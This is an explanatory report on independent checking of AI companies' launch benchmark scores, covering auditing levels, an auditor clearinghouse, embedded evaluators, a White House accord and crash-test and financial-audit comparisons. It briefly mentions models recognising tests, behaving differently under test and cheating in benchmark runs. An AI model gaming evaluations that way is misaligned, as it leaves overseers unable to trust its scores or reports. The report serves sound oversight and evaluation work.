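Rerunning a benchmark exactly is difficult even for a careful evaluator. The Frontier Model Forum says it requires a nearly identical version of the model, the original prompts and the full scoring rules, and that some of this may be commercially sensitive. For most launch scores, only the company that published the score has all three.

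## Proposals for independent validation and the objections to them

An outsider could repeat a company's launch test if the company had to hand over the model version, the prompts and the scoring rules. In 2026, researchers, advocacy groups, politicians and AI companies proposed several ways to give outsiders this kind of access. But the proposals are mostly about safety, so they would generally cover a benchmark score only if a company relied on it to argue that a model was safe.

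### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, heads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which led the work. His 47 co-authors include people from METR and Epoch AI, though not all endorse every claim.

Most outside assessments rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. Brundage and colleagues object that these sources rarely reveal the exact test conditions, or whether somebody softened or withheld a bad result. They want private auditors to interview staff and see confidential material, including training processes and internal records. Auditors could read the most sensitive files on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

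The plan has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which differ in how much the auditor must take on trust. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of a particular system, and it relies heavily on what the company provides. The best current assessments reach about this level. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, checks would be continuous, and the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

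The levels were designed for safety and security claims, but they would also suit benchmark scores. If a company announced 80% on a coding benchmark, an auditor working at roughly AAL-1 could rerun the test with the company's own harness and settings. That might expose a harness that leaks answers, but the auditor would have to trust the company about how many runs it had made. With the wider access of AAL-2, the auditor could check the records of every run to see whether 80% was the average or the best of five. To establish that nobody had trained the model on the answers and then hidden the files, the auditor would need something like AAL-4.

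As written, though, the plan would leave most such scores unaudited, because it covers only four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Unintended behaviour includes errors that harm users when a system is unreliable, so an auditor might examine a claim that an agent rarely deletes the wrong file. The auditor would probably examine a claim that the agent fixes 80% of bugs only if it were part of a safety argument, like the one Anthropic made for Claude Opus 5.

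Some of the plan's rules would be useful for scores anyway. Auditors could choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's, since a company's choice of tests can make its model look better than it is, as DeepSeek's did. Audit findings would also lapse when their assumptions no longer held, for example after a model update.

### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

A company that hires its own auditor can pick a lenient one. To prevent this, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a new federal clearinghouse in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). It would accredit auditing firms, collect fees from AI companies that opted in, and assign each of those companies an auditor. Because a company could neither choose nor drop its auditor, the auditor would have less reason to please it.

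There is good evidence from another field that such an arrangement can work. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran a two-year experiment to change this. For some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. Those auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so random assignment may not explain all of the improvement. It also helped that someone could remeasure a chimney's emissions, which is harder to do with an agent's score.

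The American proposal is weak because companies can choose whether to take part. A company with a doubtful score could stay out, unless customers came to distrust any company that did. Garcia and Siegel Singh favour supervised private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. But the clearinghouse would also need government oversight, so it could face the same political pressure.

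The Federation of American Scientists memo also says that AI safety claims rely entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. But some evaluators are not selected by any company, such as CAISI when it tested DeepSeek's model. The memo is about safety, but a clearinghouse could assign someone to rerun a coding benchmark in the same way.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, called for outside evaluators to work inside the companies. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026).

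The letter sets five conditions. Evaluators should be independent of the company and control what they write. Companies should bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them disclose where they disagree. Evaluators should be free to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and the company should have only a limited time to remove sensitive details. They should be protected from lawsuits and loss of funding if they report something unflattering. They should also have the same access as senior employees doing comparable work, except to data belonging to customers and other third parties.

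An evaluator with that access could check nearly everything that outsiders now have to guess about a score, including which runs were discarded and which tasks were omitted. But the letter's request is for risk assessments, and an evaluator with a few weeks inside a company would probably not spend them checking the benchmark scores published at launch.

The independence condition rules out evaluators that have other significant business with AI companies, which could exclude some of the people best placed to check scores. Micah Hill-Smith, who signed the letter in a personal capacity, runs Artificial Analysis, which has AI companies among its customers. Whether it would qualify depends on how much business counts as significant. The AI Evaluator Forum wants such conditions to become standard and enforceable, and points to AEF-1, a set of terms that METR and a few others have begun to use.

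### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page accord that calls for independent assessment. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers that companies should have under the accord: internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that oversees the other three layers.

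The external auditor therefore examines the company's safety controls. A thorough auditor might look at how the company measures dangerous capabilities, because monitoring them is one of those controls. But none of these four layers requires anyone to confirm a published pass rate.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." However, the signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

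The companies have since agreed to deadlines, which the White House published on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December, but that there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The companies have until 31 January to set minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls. An auditor could therefore start work a month before there are agreed standards to audit against.

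The accord also leaves open who counts as an independent auditor, which Avani Desai criticises in Fortune. She heads Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from a rule requiring them, but the gap is real. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's safety controls, agrees to a narrow review of them and then issues a favourable report. The company could say it had met its commitment, and customers might take the report as an endorsement of the whole system.

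Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their business ties and outside review of their work. She also describes a new service from the American accountants' professional body and an AI insurance company. The service combines a standard examination of a firm's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Frequent testing makes sense because agents change so often, but the service certifies their safeguards and reliability, not their leaderboard rankings.

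### State and federal bills

California's legislature has considered both mandatory audits and voluntary certification for AI developers. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they were following the bill's safety rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify developers. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage.

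That legal defence gives companies a reason to take part, which the opt-in clearinghouse mostly fails to do. It also makes lenient verifiers more attractive to companies, because a weak certificate would protect them in court just as well as a strong one. Both bills dealt with physical and other serious harm, so neither would have made anyone responsible for checking ordinary benchmark scores.

Federal proposals have the same focus. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, includes a part on independent verification of frontier AI. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposes minimum federal standards for companies' safety plans, with independent checks on compliance. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) goes further and calls for compulsory government testing of the most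 advanced models before release, but only for the most consequential risks.

A government laboratory that tested every leading model before release would also have the equipment and access to check the benchmark scores developers publish at launch. But checking those scores would take time away from tests for dangerous capabilities, which protect more people.

### Comparisons with crash tests and financial audits

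Garcia and Siegel Singh begin by claiming that nobody would rely on carmakers' own safety assessments, but American carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards. The government tests some cars afterwards and can order a recall, and separate organisations publish crash ratings. AI companies could similarly keep publishing their own scores but face spot checks.

Euro NCAP, which has published crash ratings in Europe since 1997, is the more hopeful precedent because it has no power to ban a car. It has the support of governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups. It uses one published procedure for every car, takes steps to ensure that the car it crashes matches those on sale, and gives the result as a star rating that any buyer can understand. Carmakers at first complained that the criteria were too severe for any car to earn four stars, but Volvo earned four within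 months, and carmakers soon began to advertise good ratings.

Carmakers have also designed cars to do well on specific crash tests. In 2012 America's Insurance Institute for Highway Safety introduced a test that hits only the front corner on the driver's side, and manufacturers strengthened their cars in response. Four years later the institute tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating on the driver's side. Only one did as well. The original ratings were accurate, but buyers could easily have assumed that they applied to the whole car. Liang and colleagues found a comparable gap in o3, which was better at locating bugs from SWE-bench Verified than at locating newer bugs in the same projects.

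Financial audits are strong because the law requires public companies to have them, accountants share a set of rules, and auditors can inspect the companies' books. Even so, they failed badly at Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and $27 million from other work for it. Congress then set up a board to inspect auditors and barred them from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Companies still pay their own auditors, which can work, but it took a legal duty, common rules and supervision of the auditors.

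The table compares the two with tests of agents.

| | Crash rating | Financial audit | Agent benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there agreed rules? | Yes, one procedure for all cars | Yes, accounting and auditing standards | No, evaluators disagree even about internet access |
| What if the test leaks? | The procedure is already public, and a stronger car still protects people | Staff who know which records the auditor will sample could tidy them up | A model can memorise or look up the answers |
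| How long is the result useful? | Usually for years, until a redesign | Until the next accounts | Often only months, until a new model or harness |
| Can the subject recognise the test? | A car's body can't, though its software might | Yes, staff know the auditors are there | Yes, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with BrowseComp |

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers had uncovered the problem by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Auditors of AI agents could do the equivalent by comparing benchmark results with results on real work that doesn't look like a test. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software on purpose, but a model might learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it, which an auditor looking only for deliberate fraud could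 miss.

Frequent new releases would make a validator's certificates less useful, but not false. A financial auditor's opinion covers accounts for a particular period and stays accurate after the company changes. A certificate could likewise state that a named version of a model scored 80% in a named harness on a certain date. Issuing the certificate before buyers have moved to a newer model would be harder than keeping it accurate.

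### Audits that prove little or change nothing

Access to a company does not guarantee useful evidence. METR had records of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs but could not robustly estimate the model's time horizon because it was unclear how to count the cheating. Krywko reports a broader problem in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, which is that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. This is a strong objection to relying on audits to show that a model is safe, but a weaker objection to checking a published score. An auditor can establish how the company ran the test and whether the score follows from the records without determining how capable the model is.

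A certificate might also make a bad benchmark seem more trustworthy. If a validator had certified scores on SWE-bench Verified throughout 2025, every certificate could have been accurate, but buyers would have had more confidence in a test that OpenAI soon abandoned as flawed and contaminated. Brundage and colleagues similarly warn that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise".

A partial answer is to certify the run and the benchmark separately. A validator could confirm that a company had followed the published rules, and list the benchmark's known faults beside the score, much as Ganhotra proposes for leaderboards. Some buyers would still look only at the certification, so the validator would also need the power to stop certifying scores on a benchmark once the evidence against it was strong enough, and would have to use that power before the benchmark's sponsor gave up on it.

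Companies may also ignore what auditors find, which the Belfer Center's review suggests is common. Under OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework, the evaluator could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead once a deadline had passed (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). If a model is dangerous, publishing a critical report after its release may not be enough.

Publishing an auditor's findings may well be enough to deal with a disputed coding score, because a customer who reads that an agent passed 60% of tasks instead of 80% can choose another product, however the company responds. This works only if the auditor can publish without the company's permission, so for scores, the Evaluator Forum's condition on publication matters more than an auditor's power to halt a release.

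Keeping auditors independent may be harder. Central payment and random assignment would remove some of the incentive to please a company, but few people know how to test the most advanced models, and many of them have worked at an AI company or might want to. Brundage and colleagues propose a waiting period for people who move between the companies and the auditors. They also want the number of auditors to grow quickly, which a waiting period would make harder. The shortage may be less severe for score checks, since rerunning a benchmark takes less specialised knowledge than judging whether a model could help build a weapon.

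### The burden on small developers

Desai warns that expensive assessments could shut out smaller firms. OpenAI could afford a bill like the one for ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra, but a start-up with ten employees probably could not. Large companies might welcome compulsory certification if it kept smaller competitors out of the comparison.

A validator could avoid most of this by applying the rules only to companies above a certain revenue, as ARC Prize does when it chooses commercial models to test. Small developers could still volunteer, and larger companies could perhaps subsidize them through the clearinghouse's fees.

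Random spot checks would also cut the cost for everyone. Suppose a launch table contains 40 scores, four of them inflated, and a validator picks ten at random after the company has published them. If a rerun always exposes an inflated score, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{36}{10}}{\binom{40}{10}} \approx 70\%.$$

Rerunning a quarter of the scores would therefore give a dishonest company good reason to worry, if the validator published its findings. If only one score in the table is inflated, the chance of catching it falls to 25%. Real reruns are less reliable than this calculation assumes, because a gap of several points can come from the harness or from chance. The company would have to save its settings and transcripts for all 40 tests, since it could not know which ten the validator would choose. Saving them costs far less than rerunning the tests, and they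 would let the validator tell whether an agent had cheated or just had an unlucky run.
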